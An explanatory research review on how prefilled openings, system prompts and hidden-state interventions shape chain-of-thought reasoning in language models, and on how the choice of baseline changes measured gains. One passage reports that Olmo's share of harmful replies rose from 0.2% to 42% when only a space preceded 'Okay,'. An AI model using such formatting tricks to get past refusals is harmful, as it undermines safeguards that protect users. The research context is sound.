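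One reason is that reinforcement learning makes the same opening more common. When Wang and colleagues trained Olmo themselves, its probability of using this opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65. Given the same preceding text, the trained and untrained models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens and only slightly after that.

They then had one model write the opening and the other finish the reply. Here the opening ended two tokens after the first blank line, so it was sometimes longer than the cue.

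| Model that wrote the opening | Model that wrote the rest | MATH-500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7 |
| Base | Trained | 43.7 |
| Trained | Base | 77.7 |
| Trained | Trained | 75.1 |

On this benchmark, almost all of the benefit of training depended on the opening of the response. The trained model did little better than the base model when it had to continue from the base model's opening. In another test, the researchers changed a single weight matrix in the last layer to make the cue more likely, and this recovered much of the same gain.

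On harder problems, reinforcement learning seems to add more. On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, Olmo scored 12% without the cue, 23% with it and 35% after the Allen Institute's training. The set is small, but each score averages 32 attempts per question. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, since longer training pipelines may give a model abilities that no opening can bring out.

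### Turning "chicken" into a cue

"Okay" may start step-by-step reasoning because of how Olmo was trained. In the data for mid-training, the later part of Olmo's pretraining, the word opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions written by other models. To test whether this pairing causes the effect, Wang and colleagues took the model from before mid-training and trained three versions of it, each on 10 billion tokens.

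The first version was trained on the original text. The second was trained on the same text with "chicken" in place of every "okay". The third also used the "chicken" text, but "Okay" replaced the label "Question:" in short question-and-answer documents, to associate the word with something else. Everything else stayed the same, including the order of the data. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500, with the word placed after a full stop and a blank line.

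| Prefilled word | Original text | "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | "Okay" also attached to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |

After training on the original text, the model responded to "Chicken" by inventing a problem about chicken nuggets. After the replacement, it continued with "so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem it was given. It still used "chicken" in ordinary sentences to mean the bird.

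"Okay" still helped the model even when it was removed from the mid-training examples, because the model had already learned the association before that stage. Attaching the word to questions did eliminate the effect, because the model then responded to "Okay" with a new question instead of a solution.

The edits also raised accuracy when no word was prefilled, for reasons the study doesn't establish. The fairest comparison is therefore between prefilling a word and prefilling none within the same version of the text. "Chicken" added about 14 points with the edited text, compared with 18 for "Okay" with the original.

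These scores are low partly because the models received only a tenth of the usual mid-training. A full run on 100 billion tokens gave 77% with "Chicken", compared with 18% for the unedited model. The effect also appeared in SmolLM3-3B, where it grew with the share of reasoning traces in the data.

Measurements inside Olmo agree with the accuracy scores. Wang and colleagues compared the numbers the model computed internally while writing with those it computed while reading samples of training text. For replies that began with "Chicken", the share of closest matches from reasoning traces rose from 36% to 79% after the replacement.

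### Models that already reason

The cue does less for the models most people use, which have had much more training than these base models. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version, scored 92.1% on MATH-500 without the cue and 93.7% with it. The version trained to write long reasoning scored 96.5% without the cue and 96.4% with it.

Results for Qwen3-4B show that the gain from a cue depends on what the model would do without it. The model's chat template can turn off its thinking mode by inserting an empty thinking section at the start of the reply. With thinking off, adding a blank line and "Okay" raised accuracy from 84.2% to 91.7% and roughly doubled the length of the replies. With thinking on, accuracy was 95.8% with or without the cue. The cue apparently restored some of the reasoning that the empty section had suppressed.

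Scores this close to 100% leave little room for improvement, so MATH-500 could miss a benefit that would appear on harder problems, but it can still show harm. With thinking on, an opening built around "To" lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 10 points and cut its replies to about a third of their length, even though that opening had helped the base version.

### From a prefilled word to a system prompt

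Prefilling is a stronger intervention than a system prompt because it sets the probability of the chosen opening to 1. A system prompt is part of x, so it can only make a good opening more likely. Unlike a prefilled word, though, a system prompt can describe the task or the required format, and it can also affect how the model continues after the opening.

Based on the earlier figures for Olmo, if a new prompt doubled the share of replies that begin with a blank line, from 29% to 58%, and changed nothing else, accuracy would rise from 41.5% to about 54%. By comparison, prefilling the blank line gave 77% accuracy.

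Real prompts can change a model's opening words this much. The Allen Institute's reinforcement-trained Olmo scored 75% with the prompt used in its training but 53% with another that also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Prefilling the cue with the second prompt raised the score to 78%. The rewording made the useful opening less likely, but the model could still reason once the opening was there.

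In the retraining experiment most similar to using a system prompt, Wang and colleagues gave the model an instruction and no prefilled words. They had replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the mid-training text. When told to "Think duck duck goose", the model trained on the altered text scored 16.5% on MATH-500, compared with 6.4% for the model trained on the original text. When told to "Think step by step", the models scored 14.9% and 12.2% respectively, so the nonsense phrase had become at least as effective.

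This shows that an instruction can get its effect from the text that surrounded it in training, even if its words don't describe a method. Meaning may still matter, since a request to list the known quantities, for example, names a specific step. The scores are low, and the study doesn't report a version of the prompt with neither phrase, so we can't tell how much either one added.

A cue's effect also depends on its position and on what separates it from the preceding text. When the researchers inserted "Okay" at the start of Olmo's first or second paragraph, accuracy was about 70%. From the third paragraph onward it was 23% to 30%, below the 38% without the word. In a separate test with harmful requests, 0.2% of Olmo's replies were harmful when "Okay," came after a full stop and a blank line, but 42% were harmful when only a space came before the word. A cue that works in one template may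 therefore give a different result in another.

A short opening can also work where a detailed instruction doesn't. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) describes training with a long system prompt that called for analysis, exploration, reassessment and refinement. Llama 3.1 8B couldn't follow the prompt, so the researchers dropped it for that model and prefilled the answer with "Let's think step by step" instead.

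### System prompts as trained switches

Developers can also deliberately train a model to associate a system prompt with reasoning. NVIDIA did this with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which it built from Llama 3.1. The system prompt "detailed thinking on" is meant to trigger long reasoning, and "detailed thinking off" is meant to produce an ordinary reply.

According to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the model family, the training data included pairs of replies to the same question. One reply had the "on" prompt and contained long reasoning, usually from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The other had the "off" prompt and came from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. NVIDIA trained the 8B model first on reasoning alone, then on a mixture of both kinds of reply, which taught it to respond to the switch. A later round of training on preferred replies strengthened this response.

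In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested the finished model with the switch on, with the switch off and with no system prompt. Their work is part of OpenThoughts, a project that builds public data for training reasoning models. The table shows accuracy in percent. AMC is another high-school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 GPQA questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

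| | Thinking on | Thinking off | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 61.3 | 4.0 | 70.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 45.3 | 2.0 | 42.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 94.0 | 38.0 | 94.0 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 48.8 | 88.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.9 | 34.7 | 23.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.1 | 67.2 |

Changing one word of the system prompt changed accuracy on mathematics by 40 to 57 points with the same weights. The model did about as well with no system prompt as with the prompt that turned reasoning on. Reasoning had become its default, so the system prompt was mainly useful for turning it off.

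Even with thinking off, 1,681 of 3,127 replies began with the marker that opens a thinking section. This may explain why the LiveCodeBench scores barely changed, but Guha and colleagues don't say which benchmarks those replies came from.

The GPQA score without a system prompt, 23.2%, is harder to explain. Guessing among four choices would give 25%, so the score suggests a problem with the answer format, not just weaker reasoning. Guha and colleagues also describe this condition as removing the chat template, which would change more than the system prompt.

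NVIDIA's own results show that the "off" score is a poor baseline for measuring the value of reasoning. On MATH-500, *Llama-Nemotron* reports 95.4% with thinking on, 36.6% with it off and 50.4% for the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the new model without thinking did worse than the one it came from. The score with thinking on is 59 points above the "off" score but 45 above the original Llama's, and that 45-point gain required new training. NVIDIA also used sampling with thinking on and greedy decoding with it off, so the prompt wasn't the only difference between the two runs.

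All these scores are for single attempts, which tends to favour long thinking. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that models prompted to skip their thinking section can match or beat full thinking when one correct answer among many attempts is enough. With similar numbers of tokens, skipping it usually did better. Turning thinking off can therefore make sense when software can check several short answers and keep a correct one.

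## What a system prompt changes inside the model

A system prompt affects the reply through the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The system prompt comes before the user's question, so the question's hidden states depend on it.

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much these hidden states change in 17 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 100 general questions once with each of 20 system prompts and once with no system prompt.

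### Comparing hidden states layer by layer

Their main measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). For a question of n tokens, a layer's hidden states form a table X with n rows, one per token, and a column for each number in the hidden state. Running the same question with a system prompt gives a second table, Y. After subtracting each column's average, they computed

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

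The raised T means rows and columns swap places, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In effect, the formula measures how similar each pair of tokens is within X and within Y, then compares the two patterns of similarity. The result ranges from 0, when the patterns have nothing in common, to 1, when they match perfectly.

CKA does not detect some changes, by design. If a system prompt adds the same vector to every token's hidden state, CKA removes it by subtracting the column averages, and the score stays at 1.

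Usama and Chang averaged each layer's CKA over the 100 questions and counted a layer as changed if the average fell below 0.95. They call the share of changed layers penetration. For a system prompt s and a model with L layers,

Pen(s) = (number of layers with average CKA below 0.95) / L

Between runs with identical prompts, CKA averaged 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. These figures put the threshold about 16 standard deviations below the average, not 300 as the paper states. The gap is still clear, but the exact threshold is arbitrary. Across the 14 smaller models, penetration ranged from 0% to 54.5% with a threshold of 0.90 and from 10.3% to 81.8% with a threshold of 0.99, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

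### Which models and prompts changed most

At the 0.95 threshold, Qwen-2.5-1.5B changed in 1 of its 28 layers (3.6%), Llama-3.2-3B in 10 of 28 (35.7%) and OLMo-2-7B in 22 of 32 (68.8%). Size alone doesn't explain the spread, since Qwen-2.5-7B changed in only 17.9% of its layers and the 72B model in the same family in 20.1%. The study doesn't include Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but NVIDIA's retrained version, Nemotron-Nano-8B, changed in 59.4% of its layers.

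The type of prompt mattered about as much as the model. The table shows average penetration over the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Type of prompt | Example | Penetration (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 50.3 |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5 |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2 |
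| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9 |

A fifth type, safety instructions, averaged 7.3%. Among the personas, the Shakespearean actor reached 61.2% and a kindergarten teacher 36.2%. Usama and Chang suggest that penetration is higher when the requested style differs more from the model's usual one, which is plausible, though they tested only four personas.

Some of the spread between models may come from CKA itself. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that single values in Qwen2.5-1.5B's hidden states reach about 8,000, while those in OLMo-2-7B peak at 30 to 40. A few huge values can dominate the similarities between tokens and hide changes in the other values. For this reason, *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed the five most variable columns before computing CKA. Usama and Chang's formula does not include this step. Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-2-7B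 are at opposite ends of the penetration ranking, so the measurement would be worth repeating without the outliers.

CKA also comes out too high when a table has many more columns than rows, as it does for a short question. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) got a CKA of 0.976 for two unrelated tables of random numbers with 200 rows and 8,192 columns. Correcting the bias lowered this to 0.001. For real hidden states from unrelated models, the correction lowered the average only from 0.718 to 0.646. Usama and Chang used the uncorrected formula, so they may have missed some changed layers.

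### Traces of the prompt in every layer

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a model's hidden states contain a particular piece of information. It multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. If it predicts the information accurately on new cases, the hidden states must contain it.

Usama and Chang subtracted the hidden state without a system prompt from the hidden state with one. At each layer, they trained a probe to identify which of the five prompt types had produced the difference. In the 14 smaller models, accuracy averaged 97.8% and never fell below 85%, compared with 21% for guessing. Even in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where only one layer counted as changed, all 28 layers contained information about the prompt.

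They conclude that a prompt can be detectable in every layer of a model yet reorganise only a few. The formula for CKA suggests a more cautious reading, because CKA doesn't change when a prompt adds the same vector to every token's hidden state. A probe can easily detect that addition, and it could still affect the reply, so a CKA near 1 doesn't show that the prompt had no effect on the layer.

Each prompt appeared with 100 questions, so a probe could do well by recognising individual prompts instead of their types. The model also may not use the information that a probe finds. In an earlier paper, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), Usama and Chang used probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, then removed the part of the hidden states that the probes relied on. Only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers changed. However, those probes were weak, with 66% accuracy compared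 with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome.

### Patching the changed layers

Activation patching tests whether hidden states affect the output. Researchers run a model twice, copy hidden states from one run into the other, and see whether the reply changes.

Usama and Chang ran each model with a system prompt and replaced the hidden states in five layers with those from the run without one. They did this for the five layers with the lowest CKA, then for the five with the highest. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the hidden states in the low-CKA layers changed the reply more. The exception was SmolLM2-1.7B, in which the system prompt had changed only one layer.

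This test is narrow, with ten questions that all asked for short pieces of Python code, such as a function that reverses a string. It measured the share of lines in the reply that looked like code, judging by brackets, indentation and keywords, whether or not the code worked. A model passed if one effect exceeded the other by more than 0.01, or one line in a hundred. The low-CKA layers also differ most between the two runs, so replacing them disturbs the model more in any case. The results suggest that these layers help the model follow instructions about the form of a reply, but don't show that they help it solve problems.

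### Deep changes and correct answers

Across the 17 models, those with higher penetration tended to give more varied replies to the same question under different prompts (rank correlation 0.76). Usama and Chang measured variety with ROUGE-L, which compares two texts by the longest series of words they share in the same order. ROUGE-L doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so a right and a wrong calculation may differ by only a single number. The same correct answer written in bullet points and in iambic pentameter would count as very different.

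None of the 20 prompts includes an instruction to work step by step. The CKA figures cover only the model's processing of the prompt and question, but most of the benefit of a chain-of-thought comes from tokens the model generates afterward. The study therefore can't show that deeper change means better reasoning, and other evidence gives little reason to expect it.

*Convergence Without Understanding* includes accuracy scores for the same 14 smaller models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. OLMo-2-7B, with the highest penetration, scored 27.9%, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, with the lowest, scored 55.0%. Across all 14 models, penetration and accuracy are practically uncorrelated (rank correlation about −0.07). This is a rough check, because it compares different models instead of one model with and without a prompt. Some scores also look odd. Qwen-2.5-14B, for example,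 scored four points lower than the 1.5B version.

Research on personas, the type of prompt with the highest penetration, gives more direct evidence. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that every variant of an expert persona lowered accuracy on MMLU. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details about the persona could lower scores by almost 30 points. The prompts in these studies differ from Usama and Chang's, but the results don't suggest that a type of prompt with deep effects reliably improves answers.

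### Inside a step-by-step instruction

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) traced reasoning instructions directly in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.6% on the GSM8K problems when asked for steps and 8.7% when asked for the answer alone. They then copied the hidden state of a single token from the written steps into the answer-only run, at the same layer and at the last position before the reply, and let the model continue from there.

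At least one of these patches led to the correct answer on 99.5% of the problems, including some where the original steps had led to a wrong answer. The figure is generous because the search covered every written token at about half of the layers, which comes to thousands of attempts on a typical problem. Still, the content of the hidden states mattered, since only 20.7% of the successful patches still worked when their hidden states were replaced with random numbers of the same overall size.

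Patches from the first quarter of the written steps succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter, where the answer normally appears. Patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for patches from the numbers that go into a calculation. Patches from verbs and names also tended to make the model write out its working. Many successful patches therefore seem to start the reasoning, much as a prefilled opening does, rather than supply the answer.

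He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, found a candidate for this starting signal. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B was more active under step-by-step prompts than under direct ones. They boosted it once, at the first step of the reply, while the prompt still asked for a direct answer. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% the model reached with a chain-of-thought prompt. The replies were about a third as long as those with the chain-of-thought prompt.

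The boost helped less on logic puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. It raised accuracy from 50.8% to 61.6%, while a chain-of-thought prompt raised it to 77.2%. On GPQA, the boost made no real difference, and the chain-of-thought prompt lowered accuracy by 8 points.

Instructions such as "Solve carefully" activated the same feature, and some activated it more strongly than step-by-step wording did, but accuracy was about the same. He and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to restate the problem with words like "First" and "Next" but to calculate nothing. This prompt activated the feature even less than the direct prompt did. The feature seems to indicate that the model is about to work something out, but not how well it will do so.

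*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compared two prompts that differed only in the system instruction. One called the model "a step-by-step reasoner", and the other told it to give only the answer. Over 25 tasks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 69% accuracy with the first prompt and 46% with the second. However, the first prompt lowered accuracy by 10 points on recommending films and by 9 on picking out humorous edits of names.

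Researchers patched hidden states from each chain of thought into a run where the model gave only an answer, and sorted the states by whether they led to the correct answer. Then, before the model wrote anything, they turned its last hidden state toward the average of the states that had led to correct answers and away from the average of those that had not. Accuracy rose to 85%, and replies averaged only 19 tokens.

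This method requires the correct answer to every question in advance. When Mehrafarin and Konstas used one average direction for all the questions in a task, accuracy fell back to 46%, so the 85% is a poor guide to what a fixed system prompt could achieve. The single feature that He and colleagues found, however, works across questions, probably because it separates step-by-step prompts from direct ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas were separating useful from useless hidden states within one chain, and these depend much more on the question.

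The computation behind chain-of-thought reasoning also seems to be spread over many parts of the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) studied the attention heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect, but patching a selected group moved the model's predictions toward those it made with a chain-of-thought. Switching off that group cut chain-of-thought accuracy from 65.6% to 0%, while switching off randomly chosen heads cut it to 37.5%.

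That experiment used only 32 problems, and its prompts contained a worked example instead of an instruction, so the same heads may not matter for system prompts. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compared examples with written instructions on simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Of the 20 most influential heads for each kind of prompt, 7 were the same in Llama 3.2 3B and only 4 in Llama 3.1 8B.

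The two GSM8K experiments on Llama 3.1 8B also had very different baselines. When instructed to answer directly, the model scored 8.7% in the patching experiment and 24.5% in the feature-boosting experiment. Its "direct" replies in the feature-boosting experiment averaged 17 tokens, so some of them may have included intermediate steps.

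## How to measure what the prompt added

Early evidence suggested that small models gain nothing from writing out steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested models with 350 million to 540 billion parameters, usually with eight examples before each question. The examples showed either the steps and the answer or only the answer. Showing the steps raised accuracy only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when the examples showed only answers.

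Kurtulush's 59.9-point gain on GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B shows that this no longer holds for small models in general. In 2025, Lennart Meincke and colleagues reported almost the opposite, that chain-of-thought helps most in models that don't reason unprompted, often older or smaller ones. Training has changed a lot since 2022, so each claim may be right about the models it was based on. But both claims depend on comparing accuracy with chain-of-thought to accuracy with a direct answer, and researchers get direct answers in different ways. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's direct-answer scores on GSM8K ranged from 8.7% to 24.5% in the experiments described earlier.

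In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) looked at how 20 published comparisons obtained their direct answers. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from working through the problem in its reply.

### Requested and forced answers

The usual method is to ask the model for only the answer and score whatever it returns. Ariel and colleagues call the resulting accuracy the requested baseline. They also measure a forced baseline, for which they prefill the start of the answer and cut the reply off a few tokens later, leaving the model almost no room to work through the problem.

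In November they measured both baselines in 29 instruction-tuned open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 9B. They used all 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, the 398 MATH-500 problems with numeric answers, and 25 of BIG-Bench Hard's 27 subtasks, but left one model out of the BIG-Bench Hard tests. Every prompt told the model to put its final answer inside a box command, which software can easily find.

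The chain-of-thought condition added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt and allowed up to 3,072 tokens. The requested baseline asked for the final answer without any working, but still allowed up to 1,024 tokens. The forced baseline used the same request, began the reply with the opening of the answer box, and allowed at most 16 more tokens.

One MATH-500 question asks what to multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3, and the answer is 3/2. When asked for only the answer, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model still explained the rule about reciprocals and reached 3/2 in 84 tokens. When forced to answer immediately, it wrote 10 × 3/2, which is wrong. With chain-of-thought, it reached 3/2 in 218 tokens. On this question, chain-of-thought improves accuracy over the forced answer but not over the answer-only request.

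Ariel and colleagues ran every condition with 24 prompt templates, which differed in wording, separators and other surface features, and averaged each model's gain across them. They drew the templates at random, with repeats allowed, so 14 to 18 were distinct. They also scored the replies in two ways. Strict scoring accepts a correct answer only in the required format, while content scoring accepts it in any format. Human raters checked 215 answers that only content scoring had accepted and judged 98.1% of them correct.

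### How often models reason anyway

A requested answer counts as long if it runs past 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline, and w is the share of a model's requested answers that are long. On average, w was 43% on both mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it ranged from nearly 0% to 100%. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 27.4% on GSM8K, 10.8% on MATH-500 and 2.9% on BIG-Bench Hard.

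Firmer instructions only partly solve the problem. When the prompt said "Do not show any working under any circumstances", a third of the answers on GSM8K were still long, compared with nearly all of them when the prompt didn't mention working.

A long answer may just restate the question without any reasoning. Ariel and colleagues used another language model to check 2,525 requested answers for at least one step that the question didn't already state. It found such a step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, and in at most 1% of the short ones. So w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons spontaneously.

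*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behavior in six models, the smallest of them Qwen3-4B. With thinking modes off or at their lowest setting, 99.7% of replies on GSM8K and MATH contained an explicit reasoning step. Telling the models to answer "directly without any reasoning" reduced this to 62.0%. The instruction also lowered accuracy by about 15 points in the five models whose thinking can be switched off completely.

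The answer format also affects how often a model gives a bare answer. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice mathematics questions as yes-or-no questions about a proposed answer, or as open questions. Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer to 10.5% of the multiple-choice questions, 62.5% of the yes-or-no questions and none of the open ones. The same request can therefore produce a much cleaner baseline on one benchmark than on another.

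Prefilling doesn't reliably prevent reasoning unless the reply is also cut short. Lei and colleagues began replies with "The answer is" and an open box, but let the models continue freely. Some then worked through the problem inside the box, or gave an answer and revised it afterward. Qwen3-4B almost never stopped at its first answer on GSM8K and MATH.

On GSM8K, Kurtulush capped answers at 32 tokens and did not use prefilling. The cap may partly explain Llama 3.1 8B's low direct score of 13.8% there, since more than a quarter of the model's requested answers in Ariel and colleagues' study were long.

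### Correcting for reasoning in the baseline

Ariel and colleagues compared all three conditions on the same questions to see how the long answers affect the baseline. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, accuracy was 17.7% for forced answers, 38.0% for requested answers and 46.9% with chain-of-thought. Requested answers achieved about 70% of chain-of-thought's improvement over forced answers, although the figure for the median model was 47%. On questions that models answered briefly, requested answers were correct 24.3% of the time and forced answers 27.9%.

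These figures suggest a simple approximation. Let F be a model's forced accuracy, R its requested accuracy and C its accuracy with chain-of-thought. If long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, then

R ≈ wC + (1 − w)F

Subtracting both sides from C gives the gain over the requested baseline:

C − R ≈ (1 − w)(C − F)

Ariel and colleagues call the right side the corrected gain. They tested it on Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, 79% of its requested answers were long, and chain-of-thought improved its accuracy by 16.0 points over the forced baseline. The corrected gain is

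16.0 × (1 − 0.79) ≈ 3.4 points

The gain over the requested baseline was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.9. The model was already writing out steps in that baseline, so the small gain does not mean that written steps hardly help it.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula predicts that the gain over the requested baseline is about 73% of the gain over the forced baseline on GSM8K and 89% on MATH-500. For example, a 60-point gain over the forced baseline on GSM8K would correspond to a gain of about 44 points over the requested baseline.

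The table applies the correction to four models that Ariel and colleagues tested separately from the panel of 29. Only Ministral 3 8B, with 8.9 billion parameters, is small. Gains are in points and are based on content scoring.

| | w (%) | Gain over forced | Corrected gain | Gain over requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM8K | 0.5 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 70.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MATH-500 | 31.0 | 59.4 | 41.0 | 47.9 |
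| Ministral 3 14B, MATH-500 | 34.1 | 57.1 | 37.6 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | 41.4 | 60.6 | 35.5 | 38.8 |
| Mistral Large 3, GSM8K | 0.3 | 40.6 | 40.5 | 40.4 |

The correction works well when w is close to zero, because there is little to correct. When w is high, it overcorrects in all three cases. One likely reason is that spontaneous reasoning is often shorter or less careful than a full chain-of-thought, so prompting can improve on it more than the formula assumes.

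### Why one pair in five changes order

The last two rows of the table show that the choice of baseline can change which model seems to benefit more. Llama 3.1 70B gained 20 points more than Mistral Large 3 against the forced baseline, but 1.6 points less against the requested one. Llama often reasoned even when asked for the answer alone, so its requested baseline already included much of the benefit. Mistral almost never did, so its gain hardly changed between baselines.

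In the panel of 29 models, switching the baseline reversed the order of 21% of model pairs on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Some of these reversals involved nearly equal gains, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs that differed by more than 5 points under both baselines also changed order. Changing the template had a much smaller effect. Any two templates with the same baseline ordered 92% to 96% of pairs the same way.

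Long answers caused most of the reversals in mathematics. When Ariel and colleagues recalculated the gains using only the effect of the long answers, they reproduced 66 of the 84 reversals on MATH-500, compared with 13 when they used only the effect of the short answers.

The requested baseline is also sensitive to wording. On GSM8K, rewording just the sentence that asks for the final answer reversed 13% of pairs when gains were measured against the requested baseline, but only 1% when they were measured against the forced baseline. In models whose w changed substantially with the wording, requested accuracy rose and fell with w. This is good evidence that spontaneous reasoning raises the baseline, because the model and the questions stayed the same.

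Multiplying the forced gains by 1 − w brought the ranking of the models closer to their ranking by requested gains. The number of model pairs in a different order fell from 84 to 24 of 406 on MATH-500, and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. Some pairs remthe in a different order because their values of w are similar. On MATH-500, for example, Ministral 3 8B gained more than the 14B model over the forced baseline but less over the requested one, and the corrected gains still put the 8B model first.

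The correction failed on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Ariel and colleagues set this benchmark aside until they had finished the other analyses. The baselines disagreed on 84 of 406 pairs before the correction and 88 after it. The answers are often long names, so a reply can exceed 16 tokens without any reasoning. Only 20% of the long replies contained a reasoning step. Chain-of-thought also added a median of only 0.7 points here, so small differences between the baselines could change the order.

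The forced baseline also has problems. When asked for an answer, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave a long one on only 4% of the MATH-500 questions, but prefilling the start of its reply raised its accuracy from 36.2% to 50.7%. Prefilling can evidently change an answer in ways unrelated to removing the written steps.

### Do larger models gain more?

Ariel and colleagues used both baselines to retest the claim that gains grow with size. They compared models within eight series, each from one developer and one generation. They also measured how much the gain changed for each additional point of baseline accuracy across the whole panel. The table shows this slope for each baseline.

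| | Series where gain rose with size, requested | Series where gain rose with size, forced | Slope, requested | Slope, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | −0.32 | 0.34 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.03 | 1.07 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

On MATH-500, larger models usually gained more than smaller ones in the same series when measured against the requested baseline, but this held in only half of the series against the forced baseline. Accuracy showed the opposite pattern. The slope of gain on accuracy was steep against the forced baseline, with more accurate models gaining much more, and nearly flat against the requested baseline. The size and accuracy results can differ because a larger model in one series can be less accurate than a smaller model in another. On GSM8K, either slope could plausibly be zero, but the two slopes clearly differ.

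The 2022 finding that chain-of-thought hurts small models rarely held under either baseline. The smallest model lost accuracy in zero to three of the eight series, depending on the benchmark and baseline.

Spontaneous reasoning probably doesn't explain the original finding. Wei and colleagues' baseline used examples that contained only answers, which discourage a model from writing anything else. When Ariel and colleagues placed five such examples before the requested question on GSM8K, average w fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. The 2022 baseline may therefore have been closer to a forced baseline than to an ordinary request. If so, the change since then comes mainly from the models, which are now trained on far more worked solutions.

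The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. The requested baseline shows what chain-of-thought would add in practice for a developer who plans to ask for short answers and accept whatever the model returns. If a researcher wants to know what the written steps contribute, the forced baseline comes closer to measuring that, despite its side effects.

Using the wrong baseline can lead a team to pick the wrong models for chain-of-thought. Ariel and colleagues simulated a team that can use chain-of-thought on only a third of its models and requests direct answers from the rest. On MATH-500, choosing the models by their forced gains instead of their requested gains lost an average of 13.1 points for each model chosen. A team that doesn't yet know how it will run the models can split its test questions between the two baselines.

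### Controls for testing a system prompt

A system prompt may change how often a model reasons even if the prompt never mentions reasoning, and this can make comparisons misleading. The answer-only examples lowered average accuracy on GSM8K by 5.7 points when models were free to write more but raised it by 2.9 points when answers were forced. In the first comparison, the examples also suppressed reasoning that the models would otherwise have written. A test of a system prompt should therefore report reply lengths with and without the prompt.

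Several templates are needed because small changes in format can affect accuracy. In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026), İşcan cites a finding by Sclar and colleagues that spacing, separators and capitalisation alone can change accuracy by as much as 76 points. Much of this sensitivity may come from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models with 12 templates. When they scored Gemma-2-9B by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, its accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When a language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

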